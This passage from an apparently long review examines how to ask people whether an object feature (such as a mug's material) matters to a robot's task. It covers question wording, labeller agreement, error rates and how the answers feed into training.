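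In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's points, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. In both groups that saw a number, choices shifted towards it (p < .01 for both), although the instructions did not tell people to use it. Displaying "material: 92% likely to be irrelevant" next to a robot's question would probably influence owners in the same way.

### Changing only the question

In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly but significantly towards counting points (p < .05). Asking about decision-making moved them towards low regret, but not significantly.

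The results were less predictable in a version with random teleporting tunnels. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up. The answers shifted in that direction, but not significantly. They did shift significantly towards low regret, which the researchers had not intended. The question meant to favour low regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", had no significant effect in this version.

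With nine or ten people per wording, a few individuals could have produced some of these differences. Even so, the study is a reason to be careful about choosing a question because it sounds right. All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the wording changed only how they applied a goal. The mug's owner could likewise have a settled preference and still give different answers to "Does the material matter?", "Is the material important?" and "Should I care what it's made of?"

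Designers can narrow a question until it leaves little to interpret. For example, researchers ask crowd workers whether a highlighted feature is part of the object. That question would not help with the mug, because the material is part of the mug but may still be irrelevant to the task.

### The pull of "yes"

Some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It is easiest to see in young children. In *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2013), three-year-olds tended to say "yes" in nearly every condition. Four-year-olds did so only when a live adult questioned them, and over video they tended to say "no" to questions about unfamiliar objects. The paper's explanation is social pressure from an adult in authority.

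Adults are harder to lead than four-year-olds, and a household robot has less authority over them than a grown-up has over a child. There is also some evidence that people resist suggestions from robots. In *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, misleading questions from a human interviewer reduced witnesses' recall accuracy by 40%, while the same script had no effect when a small humanoid robot delivered it. But that experiment tested memory for objects in a scene. An owner with no strong view about mugs may agree with the robot more easily than a witness would remember something that wasn't there.

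The form of the question can add to the pressure. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that human learners ended a question with "right?" when they strongly expected a "yes". They suggest a robot could use such forms to reveal what it expects, making the robot easier to understand. But an owner who is asked "The material doesn't matter, right?" can also tell which answer would be the least trouble.

If some owners do lean towards "yes", it would be safer to word the question so that "yes" means the robot should leave the feature alone. An automatic "yes" to "Does the material matter?" is at worst a false rejection, but the same answer to "Can the material be different?" can be a false acceptance, which is more harmful.

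A designer could measure the tendency to say "yes" regardless of the question by asking one random group of owners whether material matters and another whether it can be different. Let b be the fraction who always say "yes", and let q be the fraction of the others who think that material matters. The share of "yes" answers is then b + (1 − b)q for the first question and b + (1 − b)(1 − q) for the second, so the two shares add up to 1 + b. If 60% said that material matters and 55% said that it can be different, about 15% would be agreeing with anything. This assumes that the others understand both questions and treat them as opposites, which a pilot study would have to check.

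### How many questions, and how much per question

At the speeds Cakmak and Thomaz measured, a feature question takes about 14 seconds, ten for the robot to ask it and four for the person to answer. A robot could ask about all eight features of a table-top scene in under two minutes, but a room with 20 objects and five features each would take 23 minutes for a single task. If each answer had a 90% chance of being right, all eight answers for the table-top scene would be right only 43% of the time, and about ten of the room's hundred answers would be wrong. It therefore makes sense to ask only about features that a counterfactual search has already linked to a failure. People may also be unwilling to answer more questions than that, since Cakmak and Thomaz recall from earlier work that teachers sometimes ignored a robot's questions, especially ones they thought were bad.

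Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested how much people mind giving more detailed answers. Thirty-six people each played a mushroom forager and compared 30 pairs of mushrooms, which differed in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. They used scoring rules that set how much each feature counted towards a mushroom's tastiness. Twelve only chose the better mushroom in each pair. Another twelve also compared each pair feature by feature. The other twelve did both and described in words which features had been important.

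People who compared every feature took longer than those who only chose a mushroom (p = .03), found it harder to describe their preferences (p = .02) and were more frustrated (p = .01). The group that also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from those who only chose on any of these measures. Peng, Sun and colleagues think this is because describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But they also report that this group did both, so it is surprising that the extra work seemed to make the task easier. With only 12 people in each group, the test would miss a difference of 0.7 standard deviations about half the time.

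The descriptions helped the software, and models trained on this group's answers were the best at identifying the tastiest mushroom, especially when only a few features counted. Part of the benefit came from treating every unmentioned feature as irrelevant and making extra training pairs by swapping its values between the two mushrooms. The researchers chose not to ask people which features were irrelevant, because they thought the question would be redundant and the list could be long.

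Treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant is reasonable when people are reading from a scoring rule, as all 36 participants were. Someone who leaves out weight has probably seen that it scores zero. A mug owner has no such rule and may not mention material because it never occurred to them. The method limits this error by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so comparing a glass mug with a ceramic one would not lead it to treat paper as acceptable too.

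### Measured accuracy and the feeling of ease

Extra effort can make answers more accurate, though perhaps not by much. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 160 people which of two chatbot responses was more helpful. One version of the interface showed only the two texts. The other, called DxHF, also broke each text into short claims, faded the less relevant ones and drew links between similar claims. Everyone made five comparisons with each version.

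Accuracy rose from 61.6% with the plain texts to 66.3% with DxHF (p = .03); guessing would give 50%. The gain was 6.4 percentage points after the researchers excluded people who had rated themselves fully certain. Each answer took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF, so getting one more right answer took about 21 comparisons and more than six extra minutes.

"Right" here means that the participant agreed with a preference already recorded in a public dataset. This fairly tests whether people can spot the response that others find more helpful, but it would count an owner with unusual taste as wrong.

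Participants' impressions did not always match the measurements. One wrote that DxHF made comparisons "easier and faster", although participants were slower with it on average. A robot's designers who relied on such comments could have concluded that the tool saved time. Other participants found the extra information distracting and preferred the plain version for simple questions.

A question about one feature of a mug is already simple, so extra claims and links might only get in the way. Breaking the question down should help more when the edited scene changes the mug's material, colour and shape together, because the owner could then accept the new material and reject the new shape. But some features that are irrelevant individually matter in combination. For example, if either the colour or a chip is enough to identify the owner's mug, one can change but not both. Shi and colleagues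 acknowledge a similar limit in their tool, which is poorly suited to judging the tone or coherence of a whole text.

Users' time can also be spent on teaching them how to answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten participants to choose paths in the delivery game by points and ten others to choose by regret, and both groups learned to do so. When the researchers taught new groups in the delivery game and then tested them in a different game, only the points rule carried over. People who had learned the regret rule reported more trouble staying focused, and the researchers suspect fatigue. However, untrained people already leaned towards low regret in the new game, so the regret training had less room to change choices.

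### Getting used to the system

Giving feedback can also change what people think of the system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people check a face detector over three rounds of 30 images. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round. Feedback did not change it, although the researchers told some participants that it would.

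On average, people thought the detector was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who had corrected boxes were more likely to say it had got worse (p < .05). According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment the difference in trust was not significant and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = .050).

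Honeycutt and colleagues then switched to a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the system's answers, and some also edited the list of words. The amount of feedback did not significantly affect how accurate participants thought the system was, how much they trusted it, or how relevant they thought the words were. But this time participants believed the system was improving, although its accuracy again stayed at 80%. The result was the same for 144 online workers and 94 students.

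Perceived accuracy fell in one task and rose in the other, while true accuracy stayed the same in both. The researchers suspect that people resent correcting obvious mistakes but become more tolerant when the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks also differed in other ways, including length and material, so this explanation needs a more direct test.

The students rated the system's words as more relevant in the third round than in the first (p < .001), even though the system had not changed and the researchers had balanced the order of the passages. The system also had deliberate faults, such as treating "hardware" as a sign of history. The students may have become better at seeing why the sensible words were useful, or they may have got used to the system's reasons and become less critical. Either change could also affect which features people think a system should use.

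If the second explanation is right, an owner who answers dozens of questions in one sitting could accept changes they would have refused at the start. Tiredness would make this worse. A simple precaution is to ask first about the features where wrongly accepting a change would do the most harm.

### Three ways to ask about the mug

None of these experiments tested wordings for a task quite like the mug, but they give some reasons to prefer one question over another.

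The robot could ask, "Does it matter what your mug is made of?" The question is short, uses a feature anyone can understand, and is of a kind people often ask when learning a task. An owner who agrees out of habit will say "yes", which is the safer mistake. But someone who has just watched the robot crash may say "yes" because the material caused the crash. An owner who says "no" permits every material, including paper.

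A more specific version would be: "When you ask for your mug, should I bring only the ceramic one, only the glass one, or either?" This is about what the owner wants rather than why the robot failed, and the owner can't simply answer "yes". It also makes clear which materials the answer covers. However, "either" doesn't cover tin or wood, so the engineer can make fewer training copies or has to ask again. The answer might also depend on whether the owner is thinking about today's coffee or every future request, so the robot may need to add "from now on".

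The robot could instead show pictures of a ceramic mug, a glass mug, a tin mug and a paper cup, and ask, "Which of these could I bring when you ask for your mug?" As in the more successful version of the grocery experiment, the owner picks from a set, but here they pick what the robot is allowed to bring. If they overlook the tin mug, the robot only misses some training. The paper cup gives them something to refuse, which might remind them that not every material will do. However, each picture takes time to consider. An "it depends" option would be useful only if the robot could act on the owner's explanation. Pictures also bring back the problem of unintended differences. If the tin mug is smaller than the others, the owner may leave it out because of its size.

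## Agreement and repeatability among many labellers

Researchers often ask several people the same question and keep the most common answer, because any one person might be wrong. Singla and Feizi (2021) collected the largest set of such votes on visual features for *Salient ImageNet*. They used ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training photographs for each of 1,000 classes, such as "ostrich" or "volcano". Crowd workers sorted the features that a classifier uses into "core" features, which are always part of the object, and "spurious" features, which tend to appear with the object but are not part of it, like the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters.

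The features had no names, because they came from inside a neural network. Singla and Feizi used a classifier trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its input, because single units in such a network often respond to things that people can recognise. For each class, they picked the five units that contributed most to its score.

For each unit, workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies altered to amplify whatever the unit responded to. They also saw the class name, a definition and three example photographs. They chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each feature, and it counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background".

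In the first round, which covered 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes, bringing the total to 630 spurious features out of 5,000.

### What the follow-up check tested

Singla and Feizi wanted to apply each verdict to many more photographs than the five the workers had seen, so they ran a second study. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 photographs of the class that most activated the unit and showed workers the top five and bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both sets.

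The extension used a harder test, which showed workers 15 photographs from the top 260, divided into three panels. Workers looked for heatmaps that differed from the others in their panel and judged whether all three panels focused on the same thing. The test was passed by 96.48% of the core features (4,216 of 4,370) and 86.83% of the spurious ones (547 of 630). The main text says a majority of the five workers had to agree, while the appendix says at least four.

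These percentages measure only whether the same visual feature recurs in more photographs, not whether the labels are accurate. Nobody in this study judged whether the feature was part of the object, or whether a classifier should ignore it. If the first group of workers had wrongly labelled a bird's beak as spurious, the label would have passed easily, because the heatmaps would have kept highlighting beaks.

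A correct label could also fail the check. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs and part of one in another 15%. The top 260 photographs are 20% of a class, so if a feature appears in only 15% of the class, about 65 of the 260 will not contain it. This may be one reason spurious features failed the check nearly four times as often as core features, since almost every hummingbird photograph shows the bird but most do not show a feeder.

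### Part of the object or relevant to the task

Singla and Feizi originally defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. This is close to asking whether the feature is irrelevant to the task. Under this definition, workers labelled a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog is still recognisable without them. Singla and Feizi saw this as a problem and changed the definition to "not part of the object".

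The workers had arguably applied the original definition correctly. A dog whose legs are hidden behind a sofa is still a dog, and an engineer could safely add such pictures to the training data. What Singla and Feizi wanted to know was whether legs are legitimate evidence that something is a dog, which they are. The new wording gives the answer they wanted for legs, but it replaces a judgement about what should matter with a judgement about anatomy. The two can come apart in both directions:

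| | Should affect the system's answer | Should not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of the object** | The colour of a European green lizard | The material of a mug, if the owner would accept any |
| **Not part of the object** | A flame, when most of the match is out of view | Wires in front of a cougar |

The workers' question gives the right verdict on the lizard and the wires, but the wrong one on the mug and the flame.

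Singla and colleagues discuss a photograph in which the classifier correctly recognised a match mainly by its flame. They also compared correct and incorrect predictions across classes and found 101 classes in which core and spurious features had opposite effects. The spurious features seemed to cause the mistakes in 84 of these classes and to prevent mistakes in the other 17. They therefore warn that removing spurious features completely could have unintended consequences.

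Neuhaus and colleagues make a similar criticism. They argue that a spurious feature is not always harmful, since people also use context to recognise things, and they consider it unclear whether the spurious features in Salient ImageNet are harmful. They call a feature harmful only if it is enough by itself to make a classifier name a class when the object is absent. They tested this with photographs of, for example, bird feeders without hummingbirds, which four classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Their judgement that a feature is harmful is easier to defend, because the label is wrong whether or not classifiers should use context.

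The workers' question also depends on the feature having a location in the image. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which a heatmap cannot outline. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, later found such a signal in a classifier that sorted celebrities by hair colour. The heatmaps showed only that some units focused on faces instead of hair. Comparing the photographs that activated these units most and least suggested that the classifier was using race. A mug's material is hard to show for the same reason, because the heatmap would cover the mug.

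Relevance also varies with the task. Wang and colleagues report that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class. For example, a mountain is spurious for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, but core for a volcano.

No one relabelled the features in response to these criticisms. The extension kept the original 1,160 verdicts, and Wang and colleagues used the same 630 spurious features. Researchers did, however, change how they used the labels. Singla and Feizi had measured a classifier's dependence on spurious features by adding visual noise to the regions in their heatmaps. In the extension, these regions proved less reliable than the core ones and often overlapped the object, so Singla and colleagues instead added noise to everything outside the core region. This extends the original substitution by treating as spurious even things that no worker had judged.

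Wang and colleagues switched from adding noise to comparing ordinary photographs in which the spurious features were strong with others in which they were weak, partly because the results depended too much on the amount of noise. All 89 classifiers were less accurate when the features were weak, typically by 10 to 30%, so the features usually help with photographs like those in ImageNet. But in 15.7% of the classes, the classifiers did worse when the features were strong. In one of these classes, "car wheel", the photographs often showed so much of the car that the classifiers named the car instead.

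### How far the workers agreed

Singla and colleagues do not report how often individual workers agreed with each other. The raw percentage would be hard to interpret anyway, because most features are core. If two workers each answered "spurious" at random 12.6% of the time, they would still agree on 78% of the features. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

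where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With pₑ = 0.78, even 90% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project's website lists the individual votes, so someone could calculate the real figure.

Wang and colleagues reproduce one set of votes, on the mountain behind the Alpine ibex. Two workers chose "main object", two chose "background" and one chose "separate object", so the mountain counted as spurious by three votes to two. One of the workers who chose "main object" wrote that the "leg and head are focus", while two of the others said that the focus was on the mountain. The workers disagreed about what the heatmap highlighted, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex, and more votes or a clearer picture could settle that kind of disagreement.

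Voting works well when people make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. If each of five workers is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five workers each label a feature correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority label is right 94% of the time. "Spurious" labels are much less reliable than that if few features are spurious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 features are spurious and the rest are core. The majority would correctly label about 94 of the spurious features, but would also label about 52 core features as spurious. More than a third of the "spurious" labels would then be wrong, and engineers would use those labels to decide what a system may ignore. If each worker were right 90% of the time, only about 7% would be wrong. Nobody has measured the individual workers' accuracy, so either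 figure is possible.

When most people make the same mistake, voting makes the error more likely. If each labeller is right 40% of the time (p = 0.4), a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. In the study of invented animals by Sixt and colleagues, 81% of the people who saw highlighted image regions wrongly called the background relevant. A majority vote among five people from that group would be wrong about 95% of the time. The ImageNet workers answered a different question and also had amplified images, so their error rate may be much lower. But they seem to have relied mainly on the heatmaps, since their reasons in the first round contained the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times.

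Neuhaus and colleagues used two labellers instead of a crowd. A machine-learning researcher looked at ten features for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked these and rejected 15, leaving 322. This is high agreement, but the second person knew that the first had already marked these features as spurious. No one rechecked the roughly 9,700 features that the first labeller had passed over, so the number of spurious features missed is unknown.

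### Asking the same person again

Agreement between people does not show whether each person would give the same answer next week. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) provide a little evidence on this in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*. They recruited 175 people who play and watch football and showed them diagrams of shots, each with a model's estimate of the chance of a goal. Arrows showed how each of five features, such as the distance to the goal or to the nearest defender, had affected the estimate. Participants rated the explanation from 1 to 5 and then answered the question "Which features are being used incorrectly, if any?"

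This is closer than the ImageNet question to what a robot's owner has to judge, because it asks how the model should use a feature. In two pilot studies, participants saw some explanations more than once and tended to give them consistent scores. Stradiotti and colleagues do not say how consistent the scores were or how much time passed between ratings. If it was only a few minutes, people may have remembered their first answer. The result also concerns only the overall ratings, so it is unknown whether people would pick out the same features twice.

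In the main study, five people judged each of 1,050 explanations, and a feature counted as misused if most of them said so. Stradiotti and colleagues discarded any explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25. This rule excludes an explanation even when four people rate it 1 and only the fifth rates it 5. They also removed inattentive participants and two people who had never called a feature misused, although the words "if any" allowed that answer. These exclusions left 718 explanations.

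Removing contested cases is reasonable when training software to predict a typical opinion, but it also removes evidence of how much people differ. If the participants really were consistent with themselves, a split between ratings of 1 and 5 might reflect two settled views about football. Even with the contested cases removed, the software ranked a well-rated explanation above a badly rated one only about 63% of the time.

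Asking each person the same question twice can help separate careless answers from real differences of opinion. Suppose 60% of mug owners say that material is irrelevant and 40% say that it matters. Two owners picked at random will agree 52% of the time. If the split reflects firm preferences, each owner will give the same answer again, but if everyone is answering at random with those odds, an owner will repeat their earlier answer only 52% of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because someone may misunderstand the question the same way both times.

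### Facts and preferences

A majority vote makes sense when everyone is applying the same definition to the same thing. For example, there is one right answer to whether a highlighted region shows a mountain or a goat, so the majority can outvote workers who get it wrong. A robot's designers could also use a vote to check whether an edit to a picture of a kitchen changes only the mug.

Owners can differ on what counts as "my mug", and when they do, those in the minority are not mistaken. If 60% of owners would accept any material, a majority of a five-person panel will say the same 68% of the time, and a majority of a thousand-person panel almost always will. The larger panel makes a fluke result less likely, but a robot that applies its verdict to everyone will still ignore a difference that matters to 40% of owners. A vote on when a robot should keep its distance from the stove could also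 override real preferences, which differed between people in the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues.

Other people's answers can still be useful if the designer records how many people gave each answer, not just which answer was most common. If 99 owners in 100 would accept a mug of any colour, the robot can reasonably assume that colour doesn't matter and let the remaining owner correct it. If the split is 60 to 40, the robot should ask its owner.

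## Using the answers in training and limiting the harm of wrong ones

The procedure of Peng and colleagues turns the owner's answer into training data. If the owner calls the changed feature irrelevant, the procedure copies the owner's one demonstration for every other value of that feature, redrawing the images but keeping the original movements. In the table-top environment, calling an object's colour irrelevant adds 80 copies to the original demonstration. If the owner calls the feature relevant, the policy trains on the original demonstration alone.

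Suppose the instruction in the navigation game is "go to the yellow goal" and the user wrongly says colour is irrelevant. The copies then show the agent making the same journey to a red, a green and a blue goal. The retrained agent will still reach a yellow goal when it is the only one. But these examples don't teach it to prefer yellow, so it may go to the wrong goal when there are two.

The procedure repeats as long as the user reports a failure, which gives some protection against false rejections. An owner who wrongly says that material matters will probably see the robot fail with another unfamiliar mug and can then answer again. A false acceptance is harder to notice because the robot does well in the scene it has just practised. The owner may not discover the mistake until the ceramic mug and the glass cup are side by side.

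### What the error rates imply

Errors add up quickly. In an invented example, a robot asks about ten features, six of them irrelevant and four relevant. The user accepts irrelevant features 90% of the time (an assumption) and relevant ones 21% of the time (the rate in the robot study). On average, the user makes 6 × 0.90 = 5.4 correct acceptances and 4 × 0.21 = 0.84 wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.79⁴, or about 61%.

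A designer could require two acceptances before making any copies. If the second answer were independent of the first, the chance of accepting a relevant feature twice would be 0.21², or 4.4%.

| | One acceptance | Two independent acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Right acceptances, on average | 5.4 | 4.86 |
| Wrong acceptances, on average | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Right acceptances for each wrong one | 6.4 | 28 |
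| Chance of at least one wrong acceptance | 61% | 17% |

When one acceptance is enough, making the copies is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does less than 6.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of mugs but is unlikely for medicine bottles. Asking twice raises the limit to 28 times but loses about one right acceptance for every 20 features.

The balance also depends on how many features matter. If only five of a room's hundred features are relevant, the same error rates give 85.5 right acceptances and 1.05 wrong ones, a ratio of 81 to one. Even then, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 69%.

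In practice, asking the same person a second question will help less than the table suggests, because an owner who forgot about paper cups the first time will probably forget them again. The second question doesn't help at all if the owner repeats every answer.

Some features are also harder to judge than others. Suppose people wrongly accept three of the four relevant features only 5% of the time, but the fourth 69% of the time. The average is still 21%, but the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is now 73% with one answer per question and 48% with two, even if the two answers are independent.

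Errors can also cluster in certain people. If 21% of owners accept everything and the rest never wrongly accept a feature, the average is again 0.84 wrong acceptances per owner, but each owner in that 21% would have a robot that ignores all four features that matter.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Training software can try to filter out wrong answers, but patterned errors may be hard to spot. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested this with simulated teachers who compared pairs of movements by simulated robots. The software learned a reward from the answers and trained the robot to maximise it. Li and colleagues reversed 10 to 40% of the answers, either at random or in a pattern, such as when two movements looked alike or when the learned reward barely distinguished them. They trained the robots with RIME,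 which looks for answers that differ sharply from the software's predictions.

With 10% of the answers reversed, patterned errors led to a lower final score than random ones in 83% of the comparisons. The size of the effect varied greatly. For a simulated runner with 40% of the answers reversed, the average score was 309 with random errors and 2 when the errors fell where the learned reward was least certain. For a simulated walker, the average score was higher with errors between similar movements (360) than with random errors (120), because confusing two nearly equal movements teaches the robot little that is wrong. Each score is an average of only five runs, and the runs often differed widely.

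The filter did not reliably help either. Li and colleagues also tested three methods without a filter, and in 94% of cases for the runner and 63% for the walker, RIME did not perform best.

These were comparisons of movements rather than judgements about features, and no people took part. Still, the results suggest that, for the mug, accepting a slightly wrong shade of blue should do less harm than accepting a paper cup. They also suggest that a filter for surprising answers could easily miss a false acceptance, because most people would say that a mug's material doesn't matter.

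### What advice about features has done to other models

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Each person judged 56 words, and the classifier stopped using the ones they called irrelevant. Before each decision, participants saw how well the classifier would do on 100 reviews with and without the word.

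On those 100 reviews, the average F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.767 to 0.807. The improvement that participants saw on their screens did not carry over to 2,500 other reviews, where the average fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not significant (p = .230), although the published figures are not quite consistent. With the standard deviation that Wu and colleagues report, 0.019, a fall of 0.011 across 25 people should give a confidence interval that excludes zero, but they say that theirs includes it.

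Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 sessions with different data, classifiers and ways of choosing features. They found no overall benefit, but removing or replacing features tended to help when the software had only 500 documents to learn from and to hurt when it had 5,000.

A robot's owner could make the same mistake by changing answers until the robot works in one kitchen on one afternoon. But the participants could easily misjudge what would help a classifier predict, whereas an owner knows more about their own wishes. Wu and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other tasks.

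Advice can also improve a model's score on new kinds of data while lowering it on familiar data. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) showed online workers word clouds for the 30 features inside a text classifier. Ten workers judged each feature, and the software switched off those that most workers did not link to the class they supported. One classifier had learned to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts partly by their writers' names. Switching off about 14 features lowered its score on the newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects.

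The same procedure backfired with classifiers that detected abusive language, making them more biased about gender. Workers voted to switch off an average of 12 of the 30 features. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers had kept these features because they were relevant to abuse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had one person switch off every feature that involved gender words, whatever else it detected. This reduced the bias on nearly every measure, but lowered the classification score by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other.

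When a feature mixes something that should matter with something that shouldn't, neither "relevant" nor "irrelevant" is a good answer. A robot that asks about named features such as colour and material is less likely to have this problem, provided its image editor can change one without changing the other.

### Training on altered images

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the robot's situation, because a person acts as a teacher by judging altered images, and the answers go into training. For each counterfactual image, the teacher decides whether the change affected what defines the class. If it didn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. For example, if changing only a copyright tag makes a classifier predict "smiling", the altered image keeps the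 label "not smiling".

One experiment again used a classifier that judged a square's brightness by its background. A human teacher's answers improved it after a single round of retraining. When a computer answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the answers rather than from having more pictures. But random answers are much worse than a typical user's, so the experiment does not show how much harm a 21% error rate would do.

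In this method, each answer covers one picture, so a wrong answer adds at most one wrong example. In the robot's table-top environment, one wrong answer about colour can add 80 wrong examples. The disadvantage is that this method requires many questions. Bender and colleagues consider human teachers impractical when it needs answers about thousands of images. For most of their experiments, they instead used a second classifier that had learned from data without the misleading pattern.

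*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) tests advice of intermediate quality. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures of digits and of clothing in which a small square in the corner revealed the correct label. A computer supplied advice about which part of each image to ignore. The advice was correct, incomplete (covering only part of the square) or arbitrary. The table shows how much two methods of using the advice changed accuracy, in percentage points, on pictures where the square was no longer a useful clue. One method adds altered copies of the images to the training data, and the other penalises the classifier for relying on the marked area.

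| Advice | Digits: altered copies | Digits: penalty | Clothing: altered copies | Clothing: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +20.0 | +19.9 | +29.4 | +31.1 |
| Incomplete | +6.7 | +19.6 | +3.4 | +24.2 |
| Arbitrary | +0.3 | +3.3 | −1.2 | +1.4 |

Training on altered copies worked well when the advice was correct but lost most of its benefit when the advice was incomplete, because part of the square was still visible in every copy. A robot's training copies could have the same fault if the editor recoloured a glass mug but left its reflections. Arbitrary advice did little harm with these two methods, but a third method lost 22 points on digits and 37 on clothing. These results do not show the effect of a false acceptance, which would mean telling the classifier to ignore the digit itself.

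Earlier work often did not account for wrong answers. For instance, the computer experiments in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) simulated an annotator who always gave correct labels.

### Showing the owner what the answer will do

One safeguard is to show the owner the altered scenes before training. The closest test of this is *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), in which 26 non-experts corrected image classifiers. Participants compared pictures the classifier had labelled correctly with ones it had got wrong, and briefly described what the mistakes had in common. The interface then showed the pictures that matched the description and a score for how well the description separated mistakes from successes, so participants could improve the wording. Retraining with the descriptions raised accuracy on the worst-performing groups of pictures by an average of 17.1%.

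That figure is for the whole system, so it does not measure the preview's contribution. The score also measures only whether a feature is associated with the classifier's mistakes. If a robot kept dropping paper cups, "paper" would get a high score whether or not the owner wanted the robot to bring them.

For the robot, the preview would be the training copies. All 80 recoloured versions of an object would fit on one screen as small pictures, and the owner could cross out any that should not be used. This would also let the owner approve a range of values, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work. If an owner objects to eight of the 81 colours, answering only "irrelevant" produces eight wrong copies and 72 right ones. Crossing out the eight would leave only the right copies, and missing one would leave a single bad example. Nobody seems to have tested such a preview with robot owners.

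### Testing the retrained robot

Researchers routinely test retrained systems on new cases, but the cases they choose determine which errors they can find. The new tasks in the robot study could not have exposed a false acceptance. To expose one, the designer needs scenes in which the feature should change what the robot does, such as a shelf with both the ceramic mug and the glass cup. If the robot has learned to ignore material and picks one at random each time, five trials will include at least one mistake 97% of the time. The owner has to say which object is right, but pointing at a mug is probably easier than deciding whether material matters in general.

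These scenes must stay out of retraining, and designers should not keep adjusting the robot until it passes them. Wu and colleagues suggest a statistical technique that lets people reuse the same test cases safely, but they did not try it.

Bender and colleagues choose among rounds of retraining by the share of newly altered pictures that the teacher accepts as genuine changes of class, because ordinary test pictures may contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. This check relies on the same teacher as the training, so although it can expose a careless slip, a teacher who has misunderstood the task will approve a classifier that has learned the misunderstanding.

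### A second opinion from a language model

A language model could also predict whether the feature matters, and the robot could ask a follow-up question if the owner disagrees with the prediction. This use seems untested. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the language model is used before the robot asks anything, so it doesn't check the person's answers.

The comparison would be most useful if the model and the owner made different mistakes. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5 vision-language models compare images in place of a human teacher. In a simulated football task, the largest of three models was wrong about 30% of the time, and the smallest about 46%. The models often erred when the images were similar, and they sometimes overlooked a ball almost hidden by the goal, as a person might. Current models would probably do better.

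Even a better model would lack the information that this owner thinks of the glass object as a cup, so its answer would probably match the owner's careless "it doesn't matter" and conflict with the correct one. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask the owner again, but not to overrule them.

### Acting cautiously on a "yes"

The software could also treat each answer as evidence instead of a command, as Wu and colleagues recommend. In the example with ten features, a feature that the user has accepted once still has a 13% chance of being relevant. The chance falls to 3.5% after two independent acceptances. The copies could count for less in training until a second answer or a successful test supported the first. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) provides some evidence for a related approach. Its study of 48 people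 used a model of how users answer to correct for overfitting caused by their judgements of relevance, but the task did not involve robots or images.

For some features, the designer may decide not to make copies, whatever the owner says. The label on a medicine bottle is an obvious example, because the harm from one wrongly accepted answer could outweigh the benefit of any number of saved demonstrations. The strict rule about gender words in *FIND* is a partial precedent, since it overrode the workers' votes to prevent a particular harm, at some loss of accuracy. With a robot, the owner has to demonstrate the task again for each new bottle. No one appears to have measured how much of this extra work owners would tolerate.

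Some false acceptances will get past all these checks, so the software should also record which copies each answer produced. If the robot later brings the glass cup, an engineer can delete the copies that varied the material and retrain the policy from its earlier version, while keeping everything else the owner has taught it.
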